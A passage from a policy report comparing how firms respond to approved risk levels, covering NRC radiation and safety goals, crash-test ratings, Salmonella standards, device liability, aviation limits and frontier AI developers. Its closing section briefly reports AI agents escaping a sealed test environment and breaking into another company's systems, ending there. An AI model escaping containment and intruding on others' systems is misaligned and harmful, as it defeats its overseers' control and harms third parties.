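The NRC stopped taking comments on its proposed radiation rule on 31 August 2026. An official told a public meeting that the agency had refused to extend the deadline because a delay would prevent it from meeting the executive order's timetable (Nuclear News, *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, 2026). NRC representatives had earlier promised final rules in November, according to the American Institute of Physics, and Michigan Public reported that the radiation rule could take effect early in 2027. A separate NRC rule from the same order, on licensing hearings, became final on 3 November, and the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* notes that the agency had dropped some of its proposed changes. The radiation rule could also change, and the latest accounts still treat it as a proposal.

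If it takes effect, it will remove a continuing duty while leaving the limit unchanged, and the chemical and pollution records contain no such case. Reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months, so researchers would need at least three or four years of data. They would have to compare plants doing similar amounts of maintenance, and compare those plants with reactors in countries that keep ALARA. The Department of Energy has already dropped the principle at its own sites, where any change should appear sooner.

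A rise in collective dose per reactor, with maintenance held constant, would support the claim that firms drift towards a limit. So would frequent use of the 10-rem extension, which the NRC says it expects to be rare. A cluster of worker doses just under 0.5 rem would suggest that companies were managing doses to avoid the next set of precautions, although a graded system is meant to produce some clustering below a trigger. Nieh expects the proposal to affect new reactors most, but these will be harder to judge because they have no earlier record. Researchers would have to compare the shielding in their designs with that of similar plants built under ALARA.

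The record of worker doses may become less complete. The NRC proposes a threshold for reporting workers' monitoring results, and a plant that no longer reports small doses could show a misleading average. Releases into air and water should be easier to follow, since an NRC official told the August meeting that plants would still have to record them down to zero. Releases may also give clearer evidence, because higher worker doses cost a plant money by slowing repairs, while releasing a little more tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, into a river has no comparable cost. Worker doses should therefore hold steady while releases creep up if money was what kept doses low, but both should rise if ALARA was the reason.

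## Whether manufacturers stop at product safety standards

People who live near a paper mill or work at a reactor can seldom choose a safer firm, but buyers can often choose a safer product if they can see which one is safer. Researchers can use car crash tests and Salmonella tests on chicken to compare how companies acted when buyers could see the results and when they could not.

### Crash tests and the untested side

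The US government tests frontal crashes by running the full width of a car into a barrier at 35 miles per hour. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, runs other tests and publishes a rating of good, acceptable, marginal or poor for each model. It cannot ban a car or fine its maker. In 2012 it introduced the "small overlap" test, in which a car going 40 miles per hour hits a rigid barrier with only the outer 25 percent of its front, much as it might hit a tree or a utility pole. The barrier misses most of the structure that absorbs a head-on impact.

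Many carmakers were unprepared for the test but quickly began adapting their vehicles, according to Green Car Reports. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that by June 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating. Most models had also rated good for more than a decade on IIHS's older "moderate overlap" test, which uses 40 percent of the car's width, and none had scored lower for over four years. Carmakers were therefore spending money to pass tests that US law did not require, which is evidence against the claim that firms stop at the legal minimum.

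IIHS had always run its small overlap test on the driver's side, since every car on the road has a driver but many have no passenger. In 2016 its engineers ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all rated good on the driver's side. In the table, intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit.

| Model | Passenger-side result | Intrusion compared with the driver's side |
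|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Similar |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Virtually identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Up to 10 inches more |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Up to 13 inches more |

The RAV4's door opened in the crash, which could have thrown a real passenger out, and the pillar that holds the Rogue's door hinges tore off completely. These were the only two models whose left and right sides looked different when engineers removed the bumper covers. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but IIHS thinks their makers probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side alone, which a buyer could not have found out even by taking the car apart.

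Some of the difference has innocent causes. Mazda pointed out in its reply, reproduced in Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers*, that the supports for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side of any car. Normal variation between tests could explain the small gaps in the Tucson and the CR-V. IIHS had also encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that would get improvements into more vehicles sooner.

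Those causes do not account for the RAV4, because its two sides performed alike in a different test. IIHS also ran the moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both would have rated good. IIHS engineer Becky Mueller explained that countries that drive on the left run that test on the American passenger's side, so a company that sells worldwide has to strengthen both sides. Toyota had done much less to protect the passenger in small overlap crashes, which only IIHS tested, and only on the driver's side.

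The carmakers had gone beyond the law but not much beyond what the rating measured. If a government judged AI risk with a fixed set of tests, developers could likewise concentrate on the dangers those tests covered and neglect the others, and their risk estimates would still look good.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. According to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), none of the midsize cars in the first group had a poor or marginal structure, and the most urgent remaining work was on airbags and seat belts. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs rated good (Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*), compared with one of seven in 2016. The SUV comparison is loose because the two groups contained different models, and nobody tested the midsize cars before their makers knew ratings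 might come. But the improvement is large, and it came soon after IIHS gave carmakers a reason to make it.

### Salmonella before and after buyers could see it

The chicken case is closer to an approved tolerance because the government chose the acceptable level. Under a 1996 rule, the US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) tested one carcass a day at each slaughter plant until it had a set of 51. A plant met the standard if no more than 12 tested positive for Salmonella. FSIS picked 12 so that a plant with the industry's baseline Salmonella rate would pass 80 percent of the time, which implies a baseline of about 20 percent.

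Enforcement was weak. A plant that failed three sets of Salmonella tests in a row faced closer scrutiny but could keep operating, and in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that FSIS could not shut a plant down for poor Salmonella results. FSIS published industry figures without naming individual plants, so a supermarket could not use them to choose a supplier (Ollinger, Wilkus and colleagues, 2017, *Public Disclosure of Tests for Salmonella*).

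Ollinger and Bovay report in *Producer Response to Public Disclosure of Food-Safety Information* that the share of chicken samples testing positive for salmonella then rose from 9 percent in 2000 (7 percent by another figure they give) to 14 percent in 2005. They argue that a plant had no incentive to do better than the standard unless a customer required it. FSIS could also tighten the standard only if the industry's results improved, so plants that preferred a lenient standard had a reason not to improve their own results. This second reason was probably weak, because a single plant could have little effect on the average of an industry with well over a hundred plants.

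The rise in chicken looks like drift towards an approved level, but a weak standard cannot have been enough to cause it, because other kinds of meat had the same sort of standard and improved. Over the same years, the share of positive samples fell by about half in pigs and cows, by 59 percent in ground beef and by 72 percent in steers and heifers. Most chicken plants also weren't near the limit. Around 2000, about two-thirds of them had contracts with buyers that set stricter requirements than the government's rule.

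In 2006 the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) sorted chicken plants into three grades and warned that it would probably publish results unless 90 percent of plants reached the top grade. It started naming the plants in the lower two grades in March 2008. *Shaming, stringency, and shirking* (Bovay 2024) gives the figures for each period.

| Period | Who knew a plant's result | Positives allowed for top grade | Sets that earned it | Carcasses testing positive |
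|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2006 | The plant and FSIS | 6 (applied in hindsight) | 60% | 12.9% |
| 2006–08 | The plant and FSIS | 6 | 75% | 10.0% |
| 2008–11 | Everyone, for the lower two grades | 6 | 85% | 6.8% |
| 2011–15 | Everyone, for the lowest grade | 2 | 82% | 4.2% |

Ollinger and Bovay compared each of 185 chicken plants with itself over time, using yearly results from 2000 to 2010 and adjusting for recalls, news coverage, prices and the general trend. The share of samples positive for Salmonella fell by 6 to 10 percentage points after the 2006 warning and by another 3 to 5 points after FSIS began naming plants. The study has no control group because FSIS inspects nearly every chicken plant. Faster Salmonella tests and stricter buyers arrived in the same years and may account for some of the improvement.

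Bovay's later study uses the individual carcass tests and looks for a sudden change on the date of each new policy. He finds that positive samples fell by about 55 percent when FSIS started publishing names. An earlier version, *Moral hazard under discrete information disclosure* (Bovay 2020), finds no significant abrupt change in 2006, when Ollinger and Bovay find the larger effect. Both results could be right if plants responded to the warning gradually over the following two years, because Bovay's method detects only abrupt changes.

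Publication did not lead every plant to improve. Plants with good or middling records improved by another 4 to 6 points after 2007, but those with poor records did not improve significantly. Ollinger and Bovay suggest that the poor plants may have sold to less demanding buyers, so that closer inspection cost them less than cleaning up. The industry disputes that publicity had much effect. Tom Super of the National Chicken Council told Food Safety News (2017) that companies treat safety as a top priority "no matter what is posted online", but that does not explain the rise between 2000 and 2005.

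### Easing off once the grade is settled

The carcass tests also bear on whether firms stop at the line. Between 2006 and 2008, when only the plant and FSIS knew the grade, 21 percent of sets had five or six positives, just inside the top grade, and under 9 percent had seven or eight. A plant that had already missed the top grade had less to gain from care during the rest of that set, and its remaining carcasses were about 6 percentage points more likely to test positive, when the average was 10 percent. From 2008 to 2011, when FSIS was naming plants in the lower two grades, Bovay found no significant worsening of this kind. It returned after FSIS tightened the grades in 2011, when plants that could no longer avoid being named did worse on the rest of the set. Results did not cluster just inside the limit for avoiding publication in either period when FSIS named plants, and most sets were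 well below it.

He also found that plants did worse when they had more "leeway", the share of a plant's remaining tests that could come back positive with the plant still earning the better grade. A plant that could have six positives, with one so far and 20 tests to go, had a leeway of 25 percent. In 2008–11, each extra 10 percentage points of leeway went with a 2-point rise in the chance that the next carcass would test positive. Some of this could be an artifact, because Bovay compared tests within the same plant and month. If a month's total of positives is fixed, a run of clean carcasses has to be followed by more contaminated ones. He says the method may not support causal claims.

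In 2011 FSIS cut from 12 to 5 the number of positives a plant could have without falling into the lowest grade. It could do this because the industry's rate of positives had fallen by about 60 percent in four years, according to The Poultry Site's *Effects on Food Safety Performance in Chicken Slaughter Establishments* (2017). This counts against the version of the ceiling argument in which the regulator loses its grounds for asking for more, because once buyers could compare plants, the industry's own results gave FSIS a case for a stricter standard.

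The tightening may have backfired at the worst plants. Bovay estimates that their rate of positive samples more than doubled when the new grades took effect, perhaps because managers gave up on a standard they could not reach, while middling plants improved. He reports a jump of about 140 percent for the industry as a whole. This is unlikely to be a lasting effect, since the average for 2011–15 was well below the average for 2008–11. In the 2020 version, the jump appears only when he leaves out plants that later closed.

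### Approval that displaced lawsuits

In the one-firm model, an approval raises risk only if it lowers the developer's own expected loss. Approval can do this for US medical devices. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held by 8 to 1 that a manufacturer is immune from many state injury claims over a device that has passed premarket approval, the strictest review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that the ruling covers claims of negligent design, testing, manufacturing and labeling, to the extent that they would add to the federal requirements. Patients can still sue a company for breaking those requirements. Devices that reach the market by easier routes do not get the same protection.

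If the ceiling argument is right, fully reviewed devices should have become less safe after 2008, or at least improved more slowly than others. Direct evidence is thin. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and found support for two steps in the argument. Lawsuits over fully reviewed devices dropped after the ruling. Separately, devices that companies introduced during or after major litigation were safer than those they had introduced before it, judging by reports of deaths and injuries and by patents related to safety.

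Together these findings suggest that approval made devices less safe than they would otherwise be by weakening the threat of lawsuits. But the safety comparison is between devices from before and after litigation, not between devices approved before and after Riegel. Companies that had just gone through a mass lawsuit may also differ from those that never faced one. After the ruling, approvals in high-risk product categories rose relative to low-risk ones, so manufacturers apparently noticed their new immunity. They may have taken less care, or they may have brought to market useful but risky devices that they would otherwise have shelved.

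Litigation can also delay safety improvements. While companies were fighting a major lawsuit over a product category, they were about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new device in that category, and such lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during a case, because a plaintiff may present the change as proof that the original was defective. If approval ended these suits, some improvements could reach patients sooner.

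Drugs are an even weaker test. In 2009 the Supreme Court declined to give brand-name drug makers similar protection based on FDA approval of their labels. Michigan had shielded makers of approved drugs from most injury suits since 1995, but a company sells the same drug in every state, so one state's law would hardly change how carefully it tested the drug.

### What a buyer could see of catastrophic AI risk

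Carmakers and chicken plants exceeded minimum safety standards mainly where outsiders could tell which ones were safer. A pass result alone doesn't show this, because a plant with no positive samples and a plant with 12 both met the standard. Similarly, if the public learned only that two AI developers had met a 1 percent risk limit, it could not distinguish a developer at 0.9 percent from one at 0.01 percent.

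Customers can now read a developer's safety framework, its reports of capability tests, and outside groups' scores for its policies. These allow a rough comparison of procedures but give little information about the probability of a catastrophe. Experience with the product doesn't help either, because a chatbot can be reliable every day for years while its developer runs a serious risk in training the next model.

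Publishing risk estimates would address part of the problem, and how to publish them is a question for the tolerance's design. But car buyers also respond to ratings because a safer car protects them and their families. Suppose an AI developer has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that would kill one person in a hundred. Each person's chance of dying is then one in 100,000 a year. A customer who switches to a safer company still faces nearly all of that risk, because one lost sale does not change how the developer trains its models. Most of any benefit from switching would go to people who are not customers.

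Crash ratings offer a rough parallel in their treatment of pedestrians, who don't choose the cars that endanger them. Euro NCAP, the European rating program, began publishing separate pedestrian protection scores in 1997. Protection for people inside the car improved quickly, but pedestrian scores lagged for years, even though buyers could see both. In 2009 the program made pedestrian protection part of each car's overall star rating, so a carmaker that neglected pedestrians could no longer earn a top rating to advertise.

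## What happened where regulators set risk levels as probabilities

In 1986 the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, stated, largely as probabilities, how much risk of a rare disaster the industry could impose on the public. That problem is closer to the one frontier AI poses than pollution permits or crash ratings are, because those deal with things inspectors can measure. The NRC has since cited the 1986 level when it declined to order safety measures, while plant owners' own estimates of the risk have fallen well below it.

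### The 1986 safety goals

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission asked the NRC to state its safety objectives more clearly. The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes the drafts that followed. In 1980 the agency's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, proposed an upper limit and a lower goal for each kind of risk. Plants would also have had to reduce risk beyond those numbers wherever a measure cost less than $1 million per cancer death averted, or $5 million per early death averted.

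The Commission's 1982 draft kept part of this idea. It applied the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") principle to society's risk from accidents and valued further reductions at $1,000 per person-rem of radiation avoided. In the 1983 version, the Commission deleted the ALARA wording and told its staff to do no further cost-benefit analysis for a plant that met every objective. US regulators had considered a continuing duty to reduce accident risk and dropped it. They kept ALARA for worker doses, and according to NRC (2012) slides, it keeps those doses below the limit.

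The final policy sets two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health, and their risk to society should be no greater than that of other ways of generating electricity. Two "quantitative health objectives" make these goals measurable by capping the risk from a plant at 0.1 percent of a risk people already face.

| Objective | Whose risk it covers | Existing yearly risk | 0.1 percent of that risk |
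|---|---|---|---|
| Early death from a reactor accident | Average person within 1 mile | 5 in 10,000, from all accidents | 5 in 10 million |
| Death from cancer caused by the plant | Average person within 10 miles | 2 in 1,000, from all cancers | 2 in a million |

To check a plant against these figures, analysts have to model the weather, the evacuation and the effects of radiation. The NRC usually works with the probability of an earlier step in the accident, damage to the reactor core. In 1990 the Commission endorsed a benchmark for core damage of one in 10,000 per reactor per year. The staff later added a benchmark of one in 100,000 for a large release that happens before people nearby can leave.

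The core-damage figure was much stricter than the cancer objective. *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools* (von Hippel and Schoeppner, 2016) cites an NRC staff estimate that a large release from a pool of used fuel would give the average person within 10 miles a 4.4 in 10,000 chance of dying of cancer. Every site could have such a release once in 220 years without exceeding the objective of 2 in a million. With 61 operating plants, that would allow a major accident somewhere in the United States about every four years. If every damaged core leaked badly, the core-damage figure would permit a release once in 10,000 years, which would put the cancer risk at about 1/45 of the objective.

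The objective is easy to meet because it counts deaths among people who live close to the plant, and the models assume that those people leave. In the NRC transcript *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee* (2015), Vinod Mubayi, who spent decades calculating accident consequences at Brookhaven National Laboratory, says that the objectives "always get satisfied". He argues that even the 2011 Fukushima accident met them, although it forced more than 90,000 people from their homes for years.

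George Apostolakis, a former NRC commissioner, rejects this use of Fukushima. He argues in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Regulatory Policies and Practices* (2023) that nobody can test a probability against the outcome of a single accident. He is convinced that a proper risk study before 2011 would have shown a breach of every goal, because the seawall at Fukushima was about 5 meters high and experts expected the worst tsunami to exceed 15 meters. His argument is stronger for core damage than for the health objectives, which evacuation makes hard to exceed.

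These levels are goals as this report uses the word, because a plant that misses one has not broken the law. Apostolakis says that the NRC could accept a plant at 2 in 10,000 if there was good evidence that it could not do better. But when an engineer at one plant mistakenly reported a figure above one in 1,000, NRC staff immediately sent a team to check it. Apostolakis says of plants that meet the goal, "If you're below it's fine."

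The Commission has resisted changes to the goals, and their text has stayed the same since 1986. It refused a staff proposal to apply them to whole sites, which would have required a site with four reactors to meet the same figure as a site with one. In 2000 the staff suggested adding a statement about harm to the environment, and the Commission declined to issue the revised policy.

### How the goals became guidance on when to stop

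In 1990 the Commission told its staff that the safety goals define "how safe is safe enough" and should be treated as "guidance on how far to go when proposing safety enhancements", as quoted in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000). The instruction applied to the regulator's proposals and did not stop plant owners from doing more.

It worked together with the backfit rule, which governs new requirements on plants the NRC has already licensed. If a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the NRC must order it regardless of cost. A federal appeals court required this in 1987, after the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged an earlier version of the rule that let the agency weigh cost in every case. Beyond adequate protection, the NRC can order an improvement only if it would substantially increase safety and its benefits would justify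 its cost. Travers describes the region where improvements fail this test as one where "backfitting is not allowed", apart from changes needed to bring a plant back into compliance with existing rules.

The staff uses the goals to decide what counts as substantial. Under guidelines issued in 1995, a measure clearly passes if it lowers the yearly probability of core damage by one in 10,000 or more. The staff examines smaller reductions more closely, especially where the containment would hold up well, and normally drops a measure if the reduction is less than one in a million.

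This test becomes harder to pass as plants become safer. Suppose a plant's yearly core-damage probability is 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the benchmark. Even a measure that eliminated core damage would lower the probability by only 2 in 100,000. Ten measures that each removed a tenth of the risk would each lower it by 2 in a million, and the staff would struggle to justify any of them alone. The regulator therefore has fewer grounds for requiring further measures as a plant's risk falls, as the third version of the ceiling argument predicts.

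The rule has a reasonable defense. Money spent on a tiny reduction in reactor risk could save more lives elsewhere, as an industry group argued in 1981 when it proposed its own goals. Costly requirements with little safety benefit could also close reactors, and the public could end up worse off if coal replaced them. The advisory committee estimated in 1980 that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor generates in a year.

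The adequate-protection exception also has no numerical threshold, so meeting the goals does not exempt a plant from it. In March 2012, a year after Fukushima, the NRC used the exception to require every plant to prepare portable pumps and generators for a long loss of power, although most plants' risk estimates were already within the goals. Two later proposals from the same review did not rely on this exception, and both failed.

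### Filters on containment vents

Thirty-one US boiling-water reactors have relatively small containments of the kind that failed at Fukushima. If pressure builds up during an accident, operators can open a vent to stop the containment from rupturing, but the escaping gas carries radioactive material. A filter on the vent would catch most of that material.

In November 2012 the NRC staff gave the Commission four options: keep the vent order it had issued that spring, require vents that would work during a severe accident, require filters as well, or have plants develop their own strategies for confining releases. The staff recommended filters. The staff's slides compared costs and benefits at two yearly probabilities of core damage, 2 in 100,000 and 2 in 10,000. According to Power Magazine, the NRC put the cost of a filtered vent at up to $15 million, while others estimated $30 million or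 more for the equipment.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents* quotes the staff conceding that the costs and benefits it could quantify did not justify the filters. A rough calculation shows why the low probability of core damage mattered so much. If a plant has 20 years left to run and future benefits are discounted at 7 percent a year, a $15 million filter pays for itself at a yearly core-damage probability of 2 in 100,000 only if it would prevent about $71 billion of damage in an accident. At 2 in 10,000, it would need to prevent about $7 billion.

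By mid-2015 Japan's government had approved $57 billion in compensation for people and businesses affected by Fukushima. A filter that prevented harm on that scale would therefore narrowly fail the test at the lower probability and easily pass it at the higher one. The two estimates differed tenfold, and the decision depended on which one was used. No plausible amount of operating experience could have quickly shown which was right.

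The staff instead argued that containment is the last barrier if everything else fails and that most European reactors already had filters, though it could not put a dollar value on either reason. The Nuclear Energy Institute protested that relying on such reasons would set a "serious negative precedent". One commissioner who voted against the staff wrote that its approach made the backfit rule "essentially meaningless".

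On 19 March 2013 the Commission chose the stronger vents without filters, according to the Federal Register. Accounts of the vote differ. Von Hippel and Schoeppner report that the Commission voted three to two against the staff, while Beyond Nuclear's *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation* says that only the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, supported the staff's recommendation. The Commission also asked for work on a rule requiring filtering strategies, according to an NRC letter to a member of Congress (NRC, 2013).

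An NRC paper on the rule describes how the staff at that stage compared filters and other changes directly with the health objectives. The risk of cancer near the plants was already far below those objectives. The staff had recommended filters in 2012 because the containments were weak, but it now had to show that filters would significantly reduce a risk that the NRC already regarded as very small. The Commission abandoned the rule in August 2015.

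### Used fuel in crowded pools

Reactor fuel stays hot after it leaves the core, so plants store it under water. US owners pack the fuel tightly to save money. If a pool lost its water, the metal around the fuel could catch fire and release radioactive cesium over a wide area. Moving fuel into air-cooled dry casks after five years would leave much less of it in the pool. NRC staff found that a fire in a less crowded pool would release about one-hundredth as much cesium, largely because the fire would produce too little hydrogen to blow the building apart.

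In 2013 the staff considered requiring the move. It estimated that an average fire in a packed pool would force about 3.5 million people to relocate. It put the chance of such a fire at one in 200,000 per reactor-year, or about one in 10,000 over the 21 years left on the average reactor's license. Von Hippel and Schoeppner show how much the comparison with cost depended on the assumptions about damage.

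| | Staff's wider test of the damage | Staff's official analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Damage counted out to | 1,000 miles | 50 miles |
| Value of avoiding one rem of dose | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Yearly discount on future benefits | None | 7 percent |
| Expected benefit per pool | About $70 million | $6.6 million |
| Cost per pool | About $50 million | About $50 million |

The first column uses the staff's damage figure of about $700 billion, but von Hippel and Schoeppner did the multiplication and did not apply the discount. They also object that the official analysis left out terrorism, assumed that nearly everyone could go home within a year, and assumed that no other reactor would shut down, whereas Japan closed almost all of its reactors for years.

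The health objectives would have given the NRC grounds to refuse a new rule even if the benefits had been much larger. The staff stated that it did not need to make one, whatever the cost-benefit result, if the risk breached neither objective. It expected no early deaths from radiation because it assumed that people would leave. For cancer, multiplying a fire frequency of once in 200,000 years by a 4.4 in 10,000 risk of death if a fire happens gives about 2 in a billion a year, roughly 900 times below the objective. Neither objective measures relocation, so millions of people losing their homes did not count.

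In spring 2014 the Commission voted four to one to close the matter. This was not an obvious mistake. The staff were so uncertain about the probability of a fire that the $70 million benefit could have been anywhere from about $10 million to more than $400 million. Von Hippel has also long advocated moving the fuel, and helped to propose it in 2003.

He and Schoeppner suspect that political pressure distorted the analysis. They cite Senator Pete Domenici, who recalled telling the NRC's chair in 1998 that he intended to cut the agency's budget by a third because it regulated too aggressively. If they are right, the Commission might have rejected both measures even if it had had no safety goals. But the staff had to argue for the measures in terms of the goals, and the goals made a refusal easier to defend. Several specialists have since proposed another goal, to limit the chance of displacing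 large numbers of people, but the Commission has not adopted one.

### A formal way to spend the margin

The goals also became a basis for relaxing requirements on plants. In 1998 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.174, which explains how a plant's owner can use risk estimates to support a license change. Under the guide, a change can make accidents slightly more likely as long as the plant's total risk is low.

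| Increase in yearly core-damage probability | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than one in a million | Will consider it, unless the plant's total is well above one in 10,000 |
| Between one in a million and one in 100,000 | Will consider it only if the total is below one in 10,000 |
| More than one in 100,000 | Will not normally consider it |

The guide's matching figures for large early releases are ten times lower. Owners must also meet existing regulations, keep several independent layers of protection, preserve engineering safety margins and monitor the effects of the change. They have used the guide to keep an emergency generator out of service for longer during repairs, and to test containments for leaks every 15 years instead of every 10.

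Plants can therefore use up some of their safety margin with the regulator's approval. A plant at 2 in 100,000 and a plant at 9 in 100,000 could both ask for a change that added 5 in a million, which would raise the first plant's risk by a quarter and the second's by 6 percent. Because the allowance is a fixed amount, the safest plants can let their risk grow by the largest proportion.

Under the backfit rule, the staff would also have difficulty requiring a measure that lowered core-damage probability by 5 in a million, because it would have to show a substantial increase in safety, yet the guide would let the NRC agree to an owner dropping a measure that lowered it by the same amount. Over many decisions, rules like these could push risk up towards the goal. The guide calls for the NRC to consider the combined effect of past changes, which limits the build-up but does not require owners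 to reverse it.

According to Travers, a representative of the campaign group Public Citizen feared at a 1999 workshop that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its regulations. In 1990, the NRC had reviewed a sample of plants, found that they did better than the health objectives required, and remarked that this "may or may not reflect excessive conservatism in regulations". A regulator who treats over-compliance as a sign that the rules may be too strict gives companies a reason to relax their safety efforts, even if they had not planned to.

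### Why estimated risk fell anyway

Risk estimates fell rather than drifting up to the goal. Plant owners' average estimate for accidents that start with failures inside the plant was a little under one in 10,000 a year in the early 1990s and roughly one in 50,000 by the mid-2000s. The average stayed well below the goal after Regulatory Guide 1.174 took effect.

Owners had a strong financial reason to avoid core damage. A meltdown destroys a plant worth billions of dollars, as it did at Three Mile Island, even if no radiation escapes. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, argued in 1981 that protecting this investment could require more safety than the public would demand. In the 1990s the institute set a core-damage target for new reactors of one in 100,000, ten times stricter than the NRC's benchmark, and called it an "investment protection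 goal".

The Commission applauded the stricter target and said that it "will not use industry's design objectives as the basis to establish new requirements". This promise meant that a designer could do better than the goal without bringing a tighter rule on itself. In the earlier one-firm example, the developer ran more risk because it feared such a rule. The drawback of the promise was that the NRC left its own benchmark at one in 10,000 after the industry had shown that new designs could do much better.

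Other pressures worked in the same direction. In the 1980s, after a fire and other incidents exposed weaknesses, the NRC required plants to improve fire protection and prepare for a total loss of electric power. The industry institute's plant ratings, which also put pressure on plants to lower worker doses, may have helped. Regulatory Guide 1.174 may even have encouraged some owners to reduce risk, because plants with low total risk qualified for more flexibility.

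Some of the fall came from analysts replacing pessimistic assumptions with data, which lowers an estimate without making the plant safer. Mubayi recalled a similar effect in a major NRC study of accident consequences. Its draft assumed that 90 or 95 percent of nearby residents would evacuate, the result looked a bit high, and the final version assumed 99.5 percent. The averages also leave out fires, floods and earthquakes, which at some plants add as much risk as everything else combined.

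The accident record cannot show how much of the improvement was real. US reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. If each reactor's yearly probability of a meltdown had been one in 10,000 throughout, the chance of having none in that time would have been 64 percent. At one in 50,000, it would have been 91 percent. The record is consistent with either probability, so the industry's risk could be at the goal or one-fifth of it.

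The case is therefore evidence against the claim that firms let risk rise to an approved level, though unreliable estimates weaken that evidence considerably. The result depended on the owners' own exposure to core damage, the event that the benchmark limits, which harms a reactor's owner heavily long before it harms anyone outside the plant. Owners lose much less from the wider harm that a filter or a dry cask would prevent, and the industry resisted those measures or did not adopt them voluntarily.

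### A limit in one country and a duty in another

Britain and the Netherlands both use probabilities to regulate chemical plants and other hazardous sites. British operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even if it is already below the legal limit. Dutch regulators have relied much more on fixed numbers. The best known, which applies to new housing, is a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for a person living beside a hazardous site.

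In *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005), the Dutch risk researcher Ben Ale compared the British and Dutch systems and traced the difference between them to legal tradition. Under British law, a court can decide after an accident whether an operator did everything reasonable. Dutch law is more likely to specify in advance what the operator must achieve. Ale concluded that the two systems still produced very similar results.

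This is weaker evidence against ALARP as a cure for the ceiling effect than it first appears, because the two countries started from different limits. With the same starting limit, British sites should have ended up clearly safer if an open-ended duty made operators do much more than a number did. But at hazardous sites, as at nuclear ones, the British duty applies from a risk of one in 10,000 a year down towards one in a million, which is already the Dutch limit for new housing. A loose limit with a continuing duty could therefore have led to about the same level of safety as a strict limit without one.

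Ale compared regulatory systems and their typical outcomes. He did not match individual plants or follow them before and after a change in the law, so his comparison cannot separate the effect of the duty from the effect of the number. It suggests that a government that can agree on a strict tolerance may lose little by omitting the duty. It does not support the same conclusion for a weak tolerance, such as the proposed AI cap of 1 percent a month.

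### Airliners

Regulators derived aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour from the accident record. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. The regulators allowed one serious accident per 10 million hours for all system failures together. They assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred failures that could destroy it, and allotted one in a billion to each.

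Airline safety kept improving for decades afterwards. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger's chance of being killed on a flight fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Large jets now fly roughly 60 million hours a year, so the allowance for system failures would permit about six crashes a year. In most recent years, there have been fewer fatal accidents than that from all causes combined.

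Much of this progress had little to do with the limit, which covers only the design of aircraft systems. Better pilot training, terrain warnings and more reliable engines prevented many accidents. When an investigation finds an unsafe condition, the Federal Aviation Administration can order airlines to fix it without first showing that the aircraft exceeds the one-in-a-billion limit, so meeting the limit gives a manufacturer little protection from new demands.

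The limit can also fail because of how a manufacturer classifies a fault. Boeing judged that a malfunction in the 737 MAX's flight-control software would be less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would respond within seconds. The one-in-a-billion requirement therefore did not apply, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

The US government and the industry raised their safety target for airline operations as a whole over time. In 1997 a White House commission called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. The joint safety team that took on the task reported that fatality risk had fallen 83 percent by 2008, and then set a new goal of halving the remaining risk by 2025.

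## Whether frontier AI developers' incentives differ

Reactor owners did better than the NRC's goal partly because a meltdown would have destroyed their own plants. An AI developer might lose far less from a catastrophe than the public would, and rivals can win its customers whenever it slows down. But its product becomes more dangerous with each generation, so even a developer that only wants to stay at an approved risk level has to keep adding safeguards.

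In 2026 several developers paused training or held back a model, although no government had approved a level of risk for them to meet. Developers also loosened safety commitments in 2025 and 2026, again without an approved level. These decisions show which pressures already affect developers and which of those pressures an approval might weaken.

### Pauses that no approved number required

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended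 systems without human help.

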